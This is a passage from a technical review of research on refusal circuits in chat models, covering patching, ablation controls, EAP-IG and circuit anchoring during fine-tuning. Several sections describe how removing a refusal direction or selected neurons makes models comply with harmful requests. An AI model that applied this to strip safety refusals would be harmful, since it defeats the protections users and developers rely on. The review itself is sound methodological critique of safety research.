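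A more charitable reading is that the theorem states what follows if the circuit is faithful, and the experiments are meant to show that it is. That would be sensible, but the experiments would then have to show that refusal depends on almost nothing outside the circuit, because the proof relies on this. Showing that the circuit has some effect on refusal would not be enough.

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, argue that confusion between validation metrics and identification assumptions is widespread. A validation metric describes what changed when researchers intervened, while an identification assumption explains why that change supports a particular causal claim. They list three identification assumptions for activation patching: the circuit includes all causal pathways, the patch does not activate dormant parallel ones, and the metric reflects the behaviour of interest.

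They audited ten interpretability papers and found none with a section on identification assumptions. Eight of the ten relied wholly or partly on a validation metric instead. A second audit, of 30 papers, also found no such section, but this is weak evidence because the coders worked from titles, abstracts and publication details. The coders also agreed only 57% of the time on how far a paper disclosed its assumptions. The distinction does not depend on these counts, and it applies to the experiment Liu and colleagues offer in support of their circuit.

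### Scaling the circuit up and down

To find the circuit, Liu and colleagues used 1,429 harmful prompts from three datasets and kept only the features that all three shared. They then tested the circuit on AdvBench, a separate set of 520 harmful requests. This is a good precaution, since a circuit that only reflected one dataset's wording would probably fail on another. They multiplied the activations of the circuit's features by factors from 0 to 10 and measured the refusal rate.

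In the Llama model, the refusal rate fell from 96.2% with the circuit at natural strength to 48.7% at zero, and rose to 99.4% at ten times natural strength. When the researchers scaled an equal number of randomly chosen features, the rate stayed within 8 percentage points of its mean and showed no trend. They report the same pattern in the Qwen and Gemma models, and conclude that the circuit is both necessary for refusal and specific to it.

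The drop of 47.5 points is far larger than the fluctuations in the control, so the circuit clearly contributes to refusal on prompts not used to select it. But about half of the refusals remain without the circuit, perhaps because other components can take over. With a refusal rate of zero as the baseline, the necessity score $N$ is about 0.49. Liu and colleagues do not test the circuit on its own, so the faithfulness score $F$ is unknown.

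Amplification adds little, because the gain of 3.2 points at ten times natural strength is smaller than the fluctuations in the control, and the rate could not have risen much from 96.2% anyway. Amplifying by such a large factor is also a controlled intervention, so the gain is not evidence of mediation.

The random-feature control is weaker than it looks because a random set may consist mostly of features that scaling cannot affect. Most transcoder features have an activation of zero on any given prompt, and multiplying zero by ten does not change it. The circuit's features must be active on at least some harmful prompts, because a feature with zero activation has a score of zero. A fairer control would use random features that are about as active on harmful prompts as the circuit's features. It would also help to know whether the model still answers harmless requests coherently when the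 circuit is scaled to zero.

The component *a* from the counterexample would pass this test. Setting it to zero lowers the refusal probability from 0.88 to 0.73, multiplying it by ten raises the probability to almost 1, and scaling an inactive feature has no effect. So the test cannot distinguish a circuit for which the theorem holds from one for which it fails.

### Refusal after anchored training

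The training results provide separate evidence. With the circuit anchored, refusal stayed above 95% in all three models under both algorithms, and reasoning improved about as much as without the anchor. A larger Gemma model refused 98.5% of harmful requests after anchored training and 69.9% after ordinary training, with reasoning scores of 64.6 and 64.7. After longer training of 5,000 steps, the smaller Gemma model refused 95.8% with the anchor and 61.2% without it.

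This result supports the premise. If refusal depended mainly on components outside the circuit, and training could change those components, the refusal rate should have fallen much as it did in the ordinary runs.

However, training may not have been free to change the rest of the model. The circuit's features depend on the same residual stream and many of the same weights as the other components, so keeping those features fixed rules out many weight changes that would also have affected those components. In the counterexample, anchoring *a* may keep *b* in place as a side effect, and refusal would then survive even if *a* explained little of it. The reasoning scores show that the model still learned with the anchor in place, but not that these particular features were the right ones to anchor.

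Anchoring an equally large set of random active features would help to test whether the choice of features matters. If refusal survived that too, the choice would matter little. Liu and colleagues report no such control. In *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (2025), constraining a single vector, the refusal direction, also reduced the loss of safety during fine-tuning, so success with one anchor does not single out one circuit. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026), freezing the layers where refusal appeared to be located did not reliably preserve it, though in milder tests it preserved more than freezing the same number of layers elsewhere.

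Part of the effect could also come from a general tendency to refuse. Liu and colleagues report only that the anchored model refused fewer than 18% of harmless requests, so these refusals could still have risen considerably. They give the anchor strength as 0.1 in one place and 0.8 in another. The difference matters because a strength of 0.5 kept refusal at only about 90% in the Llama model, and much higher values made the model refuse more harmless requests.

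A developer can count refusals to find out whether an anchored model still refuses the AdvBench prompts, without any theorem. The theorem would be valuable for prompts and training runs that nobody has tested, but no measurement supports its premise in those cases.

### Why a high attribution score is not enough

The proof also treats high attribution scores as evidence for the premise. An attribution score estimates an ablation's effect from the slope of the log refusal probability at the current activation, on the assumption that the slope stays constant as the activation goes to zero.

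In the counterexample with *a* and *b* both at 1, the score of *a* is 0.12, but setting *a* to zero lowers the log probability by 0.19. The scores of the two components add up to 0.24, but ablating both lowers the log probability by 0.57. The scores are too low because the sigmoid is nearly flat where refusal is almost certain. *Beyond Patching* (2026) describes this as a general weakness of gradient methods, which underestimate the effect of important components when the measured outcome is locally flat. Refusal in these models meets that condition, with rates above 96% before any intervention.

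In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) compared attribution patching's gradient estimates with the true effects of patching in 14 combinations of model and task, none of which involved refusal. For the five most important components, the average error was between 7% and 69% of the full range of effects. One attention head in GPT-2 ranked seventh by its true effect but 27th by attribution, which underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4. Attribution still found 95% of the 20 heads in that GPT-2 circuit.

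Zhang and Wang trace most of the error to the way later layers respond to a change, and correct for it by adding a term for the curvature of that response. In the counterexample, the correction raises the estimate for *a* from 0.12 to 0.17, close to the true 0.19. Researchers can also use attribution to shortlist components and then patch those. *Failure by Interference* (2025), a study of how models match parentheses, used exact patching throughout because the faster approximations had not produced reasonably faithful circuits.

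Even a perfect estimate of an ablation's effect would not establish mediation. The selection rule averages scores over harmful prompts only, so it can select a component that is equally active on harmless ones. A high score for one feature also doesn't rule out an equally important contribution from elsewhere in the model, and the theorem holds only if there is none.

### What a proof from the weights would require

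Researchers have used the weights of small networks to prove statements about what the networks do, without assuming that an explanation of the network is correct. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained transformers with one layer and one attention head to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Running such a model on all 17 million possible inputs proves its exact accuracy, 99.92% on average, but takes about 140 trillion arithmetic operations.

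They also worked out that the head solves the task by attending most to the largest number and copying it. A proof that used part of this explanation took only about 34 million operations and guaranteed an accuracy of 95.3%. Proofs that relied on the explanation more heavily were shorter still, at about two million operations, but the best of them guaranteed only 70%.

The guarantees weaken because a proof has to hold even if the parts the explanation leaves out take whatever values would hurt the model's performance most. Gross and colleagues call this a "pessimal ablation". In an ordinary ablation, researchers replace those parts with zero or an average. In the counterexample, if we know only that *b* lies between −3 and 1, then with *a* at 1 we can prove only that the refusal probability is at least 0.12. These worst cases accumulate from one component to the next, so the guarantee for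 a large model can be uninformative even if the typical errors are small.

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove something closer to the missing premise for small image classifiers. They require the circuit's output to stay within a set tolerance of the full network's for any activations the rest of the network could produce on a specified range of inputs. A separate guarantee covers small changes to the circuit's own input. To check it, they join the network and the circuit into one network with a shared input, then use verification software to search for any input on which their outputs differ too much.

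Circuits found by testing sample inputs met this second guarantee in only 9.5% to 46.5% of cases, depending on the dataset. The certified circuits met it in every case and were only slightly larger. But certification took between 3 and 50 minutes per circuit on average, compared with less than a second for sampling.

A chat model's refusals would be much harder to certify. A proof needs a precise definition of the inputs it covers, and nobody has a formal definition of a harmful request. Researchers could use a fixed list of prompts, but running the model on the list would already prove how it responds to them, so the circuit would add nothing to the proof. Further training would also change the weights, so researchers would have to redo the proof or make it cover every set of weights that training could reach.

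Work in 2026 has extended these methods but has not reached that point. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) certifies statements about attention for a small neighbourhood of inputs instead of a single input. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) offers formal guarantees for a restricted transformer architecture. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) identifies writing each proof by hand as the main obstacle to handling larger models. It outlines a way to generate proofs from sparse features, but so far only in principle. According to *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026), proof and verification methods for circuits still work only on small models.

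### Editing weights inside a circuit

*C-Δθ Circuit Restricted Weight Arithmetic for Selective Refusal* (Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) relies on a similar premise for a different purpose. Its goal is to make a model refuse more requests in a chosen category, such as crime, without refusing harmless ones. It uses a gradient method to rank MLP outputs by their apparent importance for refusal, then strengthens refusal by changing only the weights behind the highest-ranked outputs, less than 5% of the model. The premise is that refusal happens in these weights, so changing them will affect little else.

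A comparison with a broader edit supports the choice of weights. In Llama-3.1-8B, the restricted edit raised refusal of crime-related requests from 42.2% to 83.6%, while the model refused 2.6% of harmless requests. An edit that could change all the MLP outputs raised refusal of crime-related requests to 86.0%, but the model then refused 15.4% of harmless requests.

The researchers also ran a control that Liu and colleagues did not, repeating the procedure on the lowest-ranked outputs with the same training data and settings. In Llama-3.1-8B, refusal of harmful requests was on average 20 points lower than with the highest-ranked outputs. In Gemma-3-4B, the difference was less than 4 points. For health-related requests, the lowest-ranked outputs produced more refusals in Gemma-3-4B, but the model also refused 26.4% of harmless requests.

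In Gemma, then, training could strengthen refusal almost as well through weights the ranking had marked as unimportant, so the edit's success there is evidence that the selected weights can control refusal, not that they mediate it. Kasliwal and colleagues acknowledge that their ranking is "not a complete causal account" and that redundant pathways may remain. An incomplete ranking matters less for their method than for the anchoring theorem, because their case for the edit rests on direct tests of the edited model's refusals.

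## Testing necessity by removing the circuit

If a model refuses harmful requests because of a certain circuit, it should stop refusing when researchers remove that circuit. But removing enough components of any kind damages a model, and that damage may stop it from refusing as well as impair unrelated abilities such as arithmetic.

### The ablation protocol

A sound test has to separate the circuit's contribution from general damage:

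1. Find the circuit on one set of prompts, and settle every choice that could affect the result, such as how many components to remove.
2. Ablate the circuit while the model responds to a held-out set of harmful prompts, and compare its refusals with those of the unmodified model.
3. Ablate many matched random sets of components on the same held-out prompts.
4. Check that the model without the circuit still writes coherent text, answers harmless requests and does other tasks about as well as before.

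The held-out prompts protect against a circuit, or a setting, that works only on the prompts used to choose it. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026), a study of refusals on Chinese political topics, discloses that in one experiment the researchers chose the ablation strength using a set that included four of the eight test prompts. The same strength might therefore do worse on new prompts.

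The intervention also has to remove what the researcher thinks it removes. An attention layer mixes the outputs of its heads in a final projection, so zeroing part of the layer's output after that step does not remove one particular head. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, compared this mistaken method with a correct one on a copying task in GPT-2 small. The two methods' scores had a correlation of only 0.06, and their top five heads did not overlap. With the correct method, the ranking of all 144 heads was nearly the same on the discovery prompts and the held-out prompts. The top five heads also had a much larger effect on the held-out prompts than 1,000 random draws of heads did.

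Huang also recommends a continuous measure that is not already near its minimum or maximum. If a model refuses 3% of requests, ablating its safety circuit can lower that rate by at most 3 percentage points, so the test can show very little.

### One direction in 13 chat models

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues ran the best-known ablation test of refusal in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024). Two of them had made the early map of Llama-2. The new study covered 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3 families.

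They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and computed the refusal direction $r$, the difference in mean activations, at every layer and at each token of the formatting that follows the instruction. They then used 32 more instructions of each kind to pick the most effective candidate. To ablate it, they replaced every activation $x$ in the residual stream with

$$x' = x - \hat{r}\,(\hat{r} \cdot x)$$

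where $\hat{r}$ is $r$ rescaled to length 1. The dot product measures how far $x$ extends along the direction. Subtracting that part leaves everything perpendicular to the direction unchanged. If $\hat{r}$ is (1, 0) and $x$ is (3, 4), for example, $x$ becomes (0, 4).

The test set was 100 harmful requests from the public benchmark JailbreakBench, none of which overlapped with the earlier prompts. The unmodified models refused nearly all of them, and ablating the direction sharply reduced refusals. In Llama-3 8B, the share of replies with a stock refusal phrase fell from 95% to 1%, and the share that a safety classifier judged safe fell from 97% to 15%.

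In the reverse test, the researchers added $r$ to the residual stream at the layer it came from while the models responded to 100 harmless instructions. The models began to refuse these too. When asked for three benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B declined, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

Removing the direction lowered accuracy on most general benchmarks by less than 1% on average. But every model lost between 1.0 and 5.9 points on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Arditi and colleagues point out that its questions about conspiracies and stereotypes are close to topics that models refuse.

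They also tried subtracting $r$ instead of projecting it out. This reduced refusals about as much, so counting only refusals would not have shown that it disturbed the models more. Llama-3 8B's prediction error on its own replies to harmless instructions rose from 0.195 to 0.213 with the projection and to 0.441 with the subtraction.

### "Necessary and sufficient"

Arditi and colleagues conclude that the direction is "both necessary and sufficient for refusal". For Llama-3 8B, "necessary" is a fair description, since $N$ is 0.99 with a refusal rate of zero as the baseline. However, the result does not show which heads and neurons produce the refusal, because the projection erases the direction at every layer and token position, regardless of which component wrote it.

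The conclusion also doesn't extend to every later model. Winninger (2026), in *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, computed the same kind of difference vector in newer Qwen models and measured how often they answered harmful requests with harmful information. Removing the vector raised this rate from 2% to 51% in Qwen3 4B, but only from 0% to 7% in Qwen3 8B and from 0% to 6% in Qwen3 14B. Removing three directions found by another method raised it to 62% in the 8B model, but removing five raised it to only 19% in the 14B model. This measure is stricter than counting refusal phrases, because a reply that neither refuses nor helps doesn't count toward the rate. Even so, refusal in the two larger models doesn't seem to depend on a single direction the way it did in Llama-3 8B.

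The claim that the direction is sufficient for refusal is harder to defend, because Arditi and colleagues discarded every candidate that failed to induce refusal on harmless validation prompts. The chosen directions had therefore already passed a version of the sufficiency test. Finding such a direction in all 13 models is still informative, though Llama-3 70B only just qualified, with an average score equivalent to roughly even odds of refusing. The selection rule also required that ablating the direction barely change the model's predictions on harmless prompts, which partly explains why ablation did little harm to other abilities.

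Adding $r$ is also a controlled intervention. Its strength is realistic because it equals the average difference in activations between harmful and harmless prompts, but the researchers computed the vector at one token position and added it at every position. The experiment shows that the direction can cause refusal, but it does not measure $F$. Measuring $F$ would require setting the activations along the direction to their values on a harmful prompt while keeping everything else at its values on a harmless prompt.

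Elsewhere, Arditi and colleagues more cautiously describe their paper as "more of an existence proof" and acknowledge that the direction might represent harm or danger rather than refusal.

### What a random control should match

Comparing an ablated model only with the unmodified one cannot reveal how much of the effect any ablation would have had. *SafeEvo* (2026) shows how large that share can be. It ablated between 7,677 and 10,376 MLP units in each of three chat models, then ablated a random set with the same number of units in every weight matrix. The refusal rates were as follows:

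| Model | Unmodified | Circuit ablated | Random set ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 55% | 0% | 38% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 61% | 1% | 23% |
| Mistral-7B | 36% | 1% | 42% |

In Qwen, removing the circuit caused a drop of 60 percentage points, while removing the random set caused a drop of 38. The circuit clearly matters more than the random set in all three models, but without the control, its effect in Qwen would have looked far more specific than it was. Only one random set was drawn per model, so we can't tell how much the random results vary.

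Matching the number of components is the minimum. Their layers matter too, because a component can affect only what comes after it and some layers are more fragile than others. *SafeEvo* matched both the number of components and their layers.

Activation size matters because zeroing a large activation changes the residual stream more than zeroing a small one. Researchers usually pick circuit components because they respond strongly to harmful prompts, so a purely random comparison set will tend to have smaller activations. The comparison set should also be active about as often as the circuit on the test prompts. The random features in the circuit-anchoring study may not have met this condition.

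Components with similar activation sizes may still differ in how strongly they affect the residual stream. *Borrowed Geometry* (2026) ablated one attention head in Gemma 4 31B on a task unrelated to refusal. This did 2.8 times as much damage as ablating control heads with similar activations, but only 1.2 times as much as ablating control heads with similarly large output weights. Most of the head's apparent specificity therefore depended on which property was used to match the controls.

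Winninger removed up to ten random directions from Qwen3 8B and 14B without changing their refusal rates, although in the 1.7B model the rate of harmful answers rose from 22% to 45%. The larger models may have been unaffected because projecting out a random direction removes very little. In a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions, an activation typically has only about 1/64 of its length along a random direction, and it may have much more along the refusal direction. A fairer control would be a direction along which the activations vary about as much for some unrelated reason. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* used directions for sentiment and formality as well as a random one.

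The problem is smaller when researchers add a vector, because they can give the random control vector the same length. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026), which studied when models decline to answer, ran this control only once and found no systematic change as the steering strength increased.

The number of random sets limits how strong the statistical claim can be. The probability that a circuit has a larger effect than all of 1,000 random sets by chance is about 0.001. With ten sets, it is about one in eleven.

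### Ablating one neuron in a thousand

*Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search* (Herring, Naviasky and Malhotra, 2026) applies the difference of means to individual neurons. Its method, contrastive neuron attribution, records every MLP neuron's activation at the last token of the prompt. It then selects the 0.1% of neurons whose average activation differs most between harmful and harmless prompts, leaving out neurons that are highly active on almost any text.

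They tested eight chat models from the Llama and Qwen families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. They used 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts to find the neurons, and the 100 requests in JailbreakBench to test them. Setting the selected neurons to zero lowered the refusal rate from 87% to 2% in Qwen2.5-7B and from 86% to 18% in Llama-3.1-70B. The paper reports a reduction of more than 50% in every model, but its results include two smaller ones, from 84% to 47% in Llama-3.2-3B and from 90% to 58% in Qwen2.5-3B.

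After ablation, the models' average accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, stayed within one point of the original. Their text also scored at least 0.96 out of 1 for quality, but that score only penalises repetition, so fluent nonsense would pass. Some check of this kind is still essential, because in a comparison, steering at full strength made Qwen2.5-72B's text so repetitive that the keyword counter classified 98% of its replies as refusals.

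Herring and colleagues do not report ablating random neurons. They repeat the procedure on the base models and find little effect on refusal, but most of these models refused fewer than 15% of the requests to begin with, so there was little refusal to remove. In Qwen2.5-72B, the base model that refused most often, the rate fell from 35% to 21%.

The unmodified Llama-3.2-1B's refusal rate also differs between two of the paper's experiments, at 90% in one and 43% in the other. The paper attributes such differences to the number of prompts used to find the neurons, but that number can't affect a model in which no neuron has been changed. The drops within each experiment are large enough to suggest a real effect, but their exact size is less certain, and it is unknown how much of the drop would also occur if random neurons were changed instead.

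### Learned masks

*SafeSeek* finds circuits by giving each attention head and neuron an on/off switch and adjusting the switches by gradient descent. One set of switches defines a large subnetwork that should keep the model's general abilities but no longer refuse. Another defines a small circuit that should refuse by itself.

In Llama-3.1-8B, the first mask switched off 3.03% of heads and 0.79% of neurons. The share of harmful responses rose from 0.8% to 96.9% on requests from the training dataset, and from 7.9% to 81.5% on the AgentHarm benchmark. Accuracy on MMLU fell from 69.7% to 64.2%. AgentHarm is a good test of whether the circuit generalises, and the modest loss of accuracy makes it unlikely that the model had simply broken down.

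But the optimisation searches for components whose removal stops the model from refusing, so a successful removal is weaker evidence than it would be for components chosen on other grounds. The search could find a set whose removal pushes the model towards compliance even if the model does not normally rely on that set to refuse. It can also find more than one such set. Another mask removed no whole heads and only 0.32% of neurons, counting units inside attention layers as neurons, and harmful responses rose to 96.1% and 96.6% on the same two benchmarks. *SafeSeek* reports no results for random masks. A useful control would be to rerun the search without the first circuit's components and see whether it finds another set that works as well.

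The small circuit comes from a different mask, so the two results do not describe removing and keeping the same components. It keeps 0.32% of heads and 1.38% of neurons. It gave no harmful responses on either benchmark, and *SafeSeek* concludes that it is sufficient for refusal. However, a network with so few heads and neurons may be unable to write a sentence, and garbled text counts as harmless. In another experiment, where the model scored zero in mathematics, *SafeSeek* calls the low attack success rate "an artifact of model collapse". The retained circuit needs the same check of its capability, along with a count of its actual refusals.

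### Reading the effect inside the model

Chu and colleagues measured how their ablations affected the output of the refusal heads. That output fell steeply when they removed the detection heads or the safety neurons, but barely changed under random ablation. They call this "definitive causal proof" that both kinds of component drive refusal.

The experiment is causal because the researchers changed one part of the model and observed another. Zeroing the detection heads leaves everything upstream of them unchanged, so a shared upstream cause, which Chu and colleagues worry might explain the result, could not by itself make the refusal heads respond. The experiment has other, more serious problems.

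Their random control matched only the number of components. They drew ten random sets from the whole network, excluding the refusal heads. The detection heads are mainly in early and middle layers, and the refusal heads are in late ones. A random head that comes after a refusal head cannot affect that head's output on the same token, so the baseline may be flat partly because of where the random heads were. The safety neurons raise a different concern, because the researchers selected them for pointing along the refusal direction and then measured the effect along that same direction.

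Zeroing a detection head removes all of its output, including anything unrelated to harmfulness. A more selective test in the same paper replaced the heads' outputs on a harmful prompt with their outputs on the matched harmless one. This closed between 19.5% and 34.6% of the gap in the refusal heads' output in five models, but only 0.7% in Llama-3. So the detection heads' response to harmfulness accounts for at most about a third of the refusal heads' activity in any of these models.

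All these numbers are measurements of an internal score, which can fall without changing the reply. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) also uses an internal projection to measure the effect of ablating heads, but more aptly calls such projections "diagnostic".

Chu and colleagues also tested behaviour, in an appendix, by ablating the top components of all three kinds and giving the models harmful requests with adversarial text attached. Ablating 1% of components lowered the share of safe replies from 75% to 2% in Llama-3 and from 54% to 40% in Llama-2. Incoherent text would probably have counted as safe, so a loss of coherence is unlikely to explain the fall in Llama-3. This is better evidence for the circuit than the internal score, but the test has no random control. It also includes Guanaco, which gave safe replies to only 3% of the requests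 before ablation and 9% after the first 1% of components were removed. Neither experiment justifies the phrase "definitive causal proof", but together they support the weaker claim that these components contribute to refusal, by an amount that differs greatly between models.

### Dose and partial drops

Researchers can ablate a circuit gradually, by removing more and more components or by shrinking their activations in steps, which produces a dose-response curve. When Herring and colleagues shrank the activations of the neurons they were studying towards zero, the average refusal rate fell steadily while the repetition score barely changed. A curve like this is more convincing than a single point, because general damage would probably make the text worse as the ablation got stronger.

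The random-direction control should also be tested at a range of doses. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* steered models that decline factual questions. Random directions had no effect when the added vector was shorter than the activation. At a much larger dose, one of three random directions made the model give wrong answers to 16 of 30 questions it had previously declined. A disturbance that large can be enough to break refusal, whatever its direction.

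Removing more neurons does not always change a model's replies smoothly. In *Perturbation Probing* (2026), the replies changed in distinct stages. A curve with few points can also mislead. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) fitted curves to the responses to interventions of different strengths on attention heads, and leaving out one strength changed which heads passed its test.

A partial drop in the refusal rate has several possible explanations. One is that the circuit contributes equally to every refusal, but some prompts start with a larger refusal logit gap than others. Suppose ablating the circuit lowers the gap by 7 on every prompt. A prompt with a gap of 8 ends at 1, so the model will probably still refuse, while a prompt with a gap of 5 ends at −2, so the model will probably comply. If half the prompts start above 7, about half the refusals survive.

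The same rate would result if the model relied entirely on the circuit for requests about weapons and not at all for requests about fraud, or if backup components took over on half the prompts. Measuring the gap on each prompt shows whether the loss is uniform or concentrated on certain prompts. It cannot identify a backup, which can make the loss look small on prompts where the circuit normally produces the refusal.

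## Testing sufficiency by patching and restoring activations

Ablation tests whether a circuit is necessary for refusal. To test whether the circuit is sufficient, researchers restore its activations in a run where the model does not refuse and check whether the refusal returns.

### The two directions of patching

Heimersheim and Nanda use "denoising" for copying clean activations into the corrupted run, and "noising" for copying corrupted activations into the clean run. Denoising a whole circuit gives the faithfulness score, $F$, and noising it gives the necessity score, $N$.

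Denoising favours components near the output. In a made-up example from Heimersheim and Nanda, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination by raising the logit for "Prize". Restoring the neuron's activation is enough to bring back "Prize", because that activation already reflects the head's effect in the clean run. Restoring only the head doesn't bring it back, because "Peace" is still missing. Noising either the head or the neuron breaks the completion. Restoring a single late component could likewise bring back a refusal completely, even if that component is only the last step of the circuit.

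Chu and colleagues also ran their patching test on the detection heads in the other direction, copying the heads' outputs on harmful prompts into matched harmless ones. The table gives the share of the difference in the refusal heads' output that each direction explained:

| Model | Harmless outputs copied into the harmful prompt | Harmful outputs copied into the harmless prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | 0.7% | 18.2% |
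| Llama-2 | 30.3% | 65.5% |
| Mistral | 34.6% | 70.6% |
| Guanaco | 31.1% | 39.4% |
| Qwen2.5 | 31.3% | 51.5% |
| Qwen3 | 19.5% | 59.8% |

The figure in the second column is larger in all six models and more than twice as large in four of them. The two columns would match if the components' contributions added up. The maximum rule in the toy model gives the same kind of result. On a harmful prompt, other components may also be driving the refusal heads, so removing the detection heads' signal has little effect, whereas on a harmless prompt nothing else is driving them, so adding the same signal has a larger effect. A ceiling on the refusal heads' output would also produce this pattern. Whatever the cause, a researcher who denoised Mistral would credit the detection heads with twice as much influence as one who noised it.

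### Ranking edges with EAP-IG

Researchers can also patch a single edge, which changes what a later component receives from an earlier one and leaves every other connection alone.

Language models have too many edges to patch one by one. GPT-2 small has 32,491, according to *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024). One search for a refusal circuit had 260,956 candidate edges and 64 prompts, so testing every edge exactly on every prompt would have taken about 16.7 million runs. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) uses approximations because exact methods, though more accurate, need more runs as the model grows.

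Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effect of patching each edge without running each patch separately. For each edge, it multiplies the difference between the clean and corrupted activations by a slope, the rate at which the outcome changes with the receiving component's input. One backward pass through the model computes the slopes for every edge. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, found that EAP identified circuits better than ACDC, an automated search that uses exact patches. They still recommended running the exact search afterwards on the edges shortlisted with EAP.

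Like the attribution scores in the anchoring study, these estimates can be far too low when refusal is almost certain. Suppose the refusal probability is sigmoid($x$), where $x$ is 6 in the clean run and −6 in the corrupted run. Corrupting $x$ lowers the probability by 0.995. But the curve is almost flat at 6, with a slope of about 0.0025, so EAP estimates a fall of 12 × 0.0025, or 0.03.

EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), which Hanna and colleagues introduced, averages the slope over several points between the corrupted and clean runs. For an edge from component $u$ to component $v$, the estimated effect of corruption is

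$$(u_{\text{corrupted}} - u_{\text{clean}}) \cdot \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial v}\right|_{k}$$

where $m$ is the measure of refusal, $v$ stands for that component's input, and $k$ numbers the $T$ points. In the example, five evenly spaced points (−4.8, −2.4, 0, 2.4 and 4.8) have an average slope of 0.084. Multiplied by 12, this gives an estimated fall of 1.00, very close to the true 0.995. With five points, the method needs about a dozen passes through the model per prompt, however many edges there are.

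The researcher then builds a circuit from the highest-ranked edges and tests it exactly, by corrupting every other edge and computing $F$. Hanna and colleagues aimed for an $F$ of at least 0.85, a target that later studies of refusal have adopted. Because this test is exact, a poor ranking can miss a better circuit but cannot inflate the score of the circuit it finds. On one grammar task in GPT-2 small, EAP ranked edges so poorly that its circuits had an $F$ of about zero until they included 1,000 edges. When the task was to complete a sentence with the right name, EAP and EAP-IG both levelled off at about 0.6 using the logit difference, while a ranking from exact patches soon passed 0.8.

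Like a single patch, a ranking depends on the choice of corrupted run. *Beyond Patching* proposes ranking components without one, by looking for slopes that stay consistent across paraphrases of the same prompt. On 12 tasks in two small models, this worked about as well as the EAP methods or better. Most published work on refusal circuits still depends on contrasting two runs.

### Splitting refusal at layer 15

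*From Trait Vectors to Circuits* applies EAP-IG to refusal in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The researchers divide the model at layer 15, where they measure a refusal direction. They call the dot product of a token's residual stream with this direction the token's coordinate. A "reconstruction circuit" is a set of edges before layer 15 that determines the coordinate, and a "transmission circuit" is a set of edges after layer 15 that turns a change in the coordinate into a change in the reply.

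The researchers used separate prompts to find the direction, score the edges and choose the size of the circuit. They ran most of the final tests on 64 held-out harmful prompts.

A connected graph of 699 edges, 0.27% of the 260,956 candidates, reached an $F$ of 98.84% and an $N$ of 93.90%. Both scores describe the coordinate summed over the prompt's tokens and don't measure refusal.

They also depend on the study's corrupted run, which removes the refusal direction instead of changing the prompt. A component that adds the same amount along the direction on every prompt could therefore appear in the graph without mediating refusal. The study acknowledges that its graph shows how the coordinate recovers after this intervention, which may differ from how a harmful prompt normally produces the coordinate.

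### Restoring one coordinate

To connect the coordinate with refusal, the researchers took the 3,000 highest-ranked edges. This set is separate from the 699-edge graph, and its edges need not form complete paths. They measured refusal in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability that the reply opens with a typical refusal token.

The average log-odds were 4.943 in the unmodified model, and fell to −9.734 when the researchers ablated the 3,000 edges. They then kept the edges ablated but restored the coordinate at layer 15 to its clean value at every token of the prompt. The log-odds rose to 4.099. The share of the loss that this recovered is

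$$\frac{4.099 - (-9.734)}{4.943 - (-9.734)} = \frac{13.833}{14.677} \approx 0.942$$

or 94.2%, with a 95% confidence interval from 90.7% to 97.6%. In terms of probability, these averages correspond to a refusal opening about 99.3% of the time, then 0.006%, then 98.4%. Ablating three random graphs of the same size barely mattered, leaving the log-odds between 4.55 and 4.70.

When the researchers restored the entire state at layer 15 instead of one coordinate, the log-odds returned to exactly 4.943. The later layers depend only on this state, so restoring it had to produce this result, as with Guo and colleagues' final-layer patch. The result therefore provides no evidence about the circuit.

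The result for the single coordinate is much more informative. The residual stream at each token consists of thousands of numbers, and ablating 3,000 edges could have damaged refusal through any of them, yet restoring just one undid nearly all the damage.

This result is limited in two ways. The researchers had picked these edges for their effect on the coordinate, so the coordinate unsurprisingly accounts for most of the edges' effect. And when they restored the coordinate, the model's other activations still came from a harmful prompt, apart from the effects of the ablated edges. The coordinate was enough to bring back refusal in that setting, but it might not be enough to produce refusal on a harmless prompt.

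The loss of 14.677 is also larger than the loss from deleting the coordinate. Removing the refusal direction at layer 15 alone lowered the log-odds by about 9, to −4.064. Ablating the edges may have pushed the coordinate below zero, or changed other parts of the state that affect how strongly later layers respond to it. So the 94.2% is a share of the loss from this ablation, and we can't conclude that the coordinate accounts for 94.2% of refusal.

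The researchers also let the model write full replies to the 64 prompts. It refused 93.8% of them normally, 6.3% with the direction removed everywhere, 95.3% with only the 3,000 edges clean, and 20.3% with those edges ablated. With the refusal rate as the outcome, $F$ is about 1.02 and $N$ is about 0.84. This is good evidence that the edges matter for whole replies as well as the first token, at least when the comparison is a model without the refusal direction.

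### Two-stage and direct circuits

An ordinary search for a refusal circuit goes straight from the input to the output, without singling out any layer. The researchers compared direct circuits found this way with a two-stage circuit, which joined the 699-edge graph to another 10,000 edges after layer 15. With 10,699 edges each, the two-stage circuit had an $F$ of 85.61% for refusal and the direct circuit had 71.10%. The first connected circuit from the direct search to score about as high had 21,605 edges.

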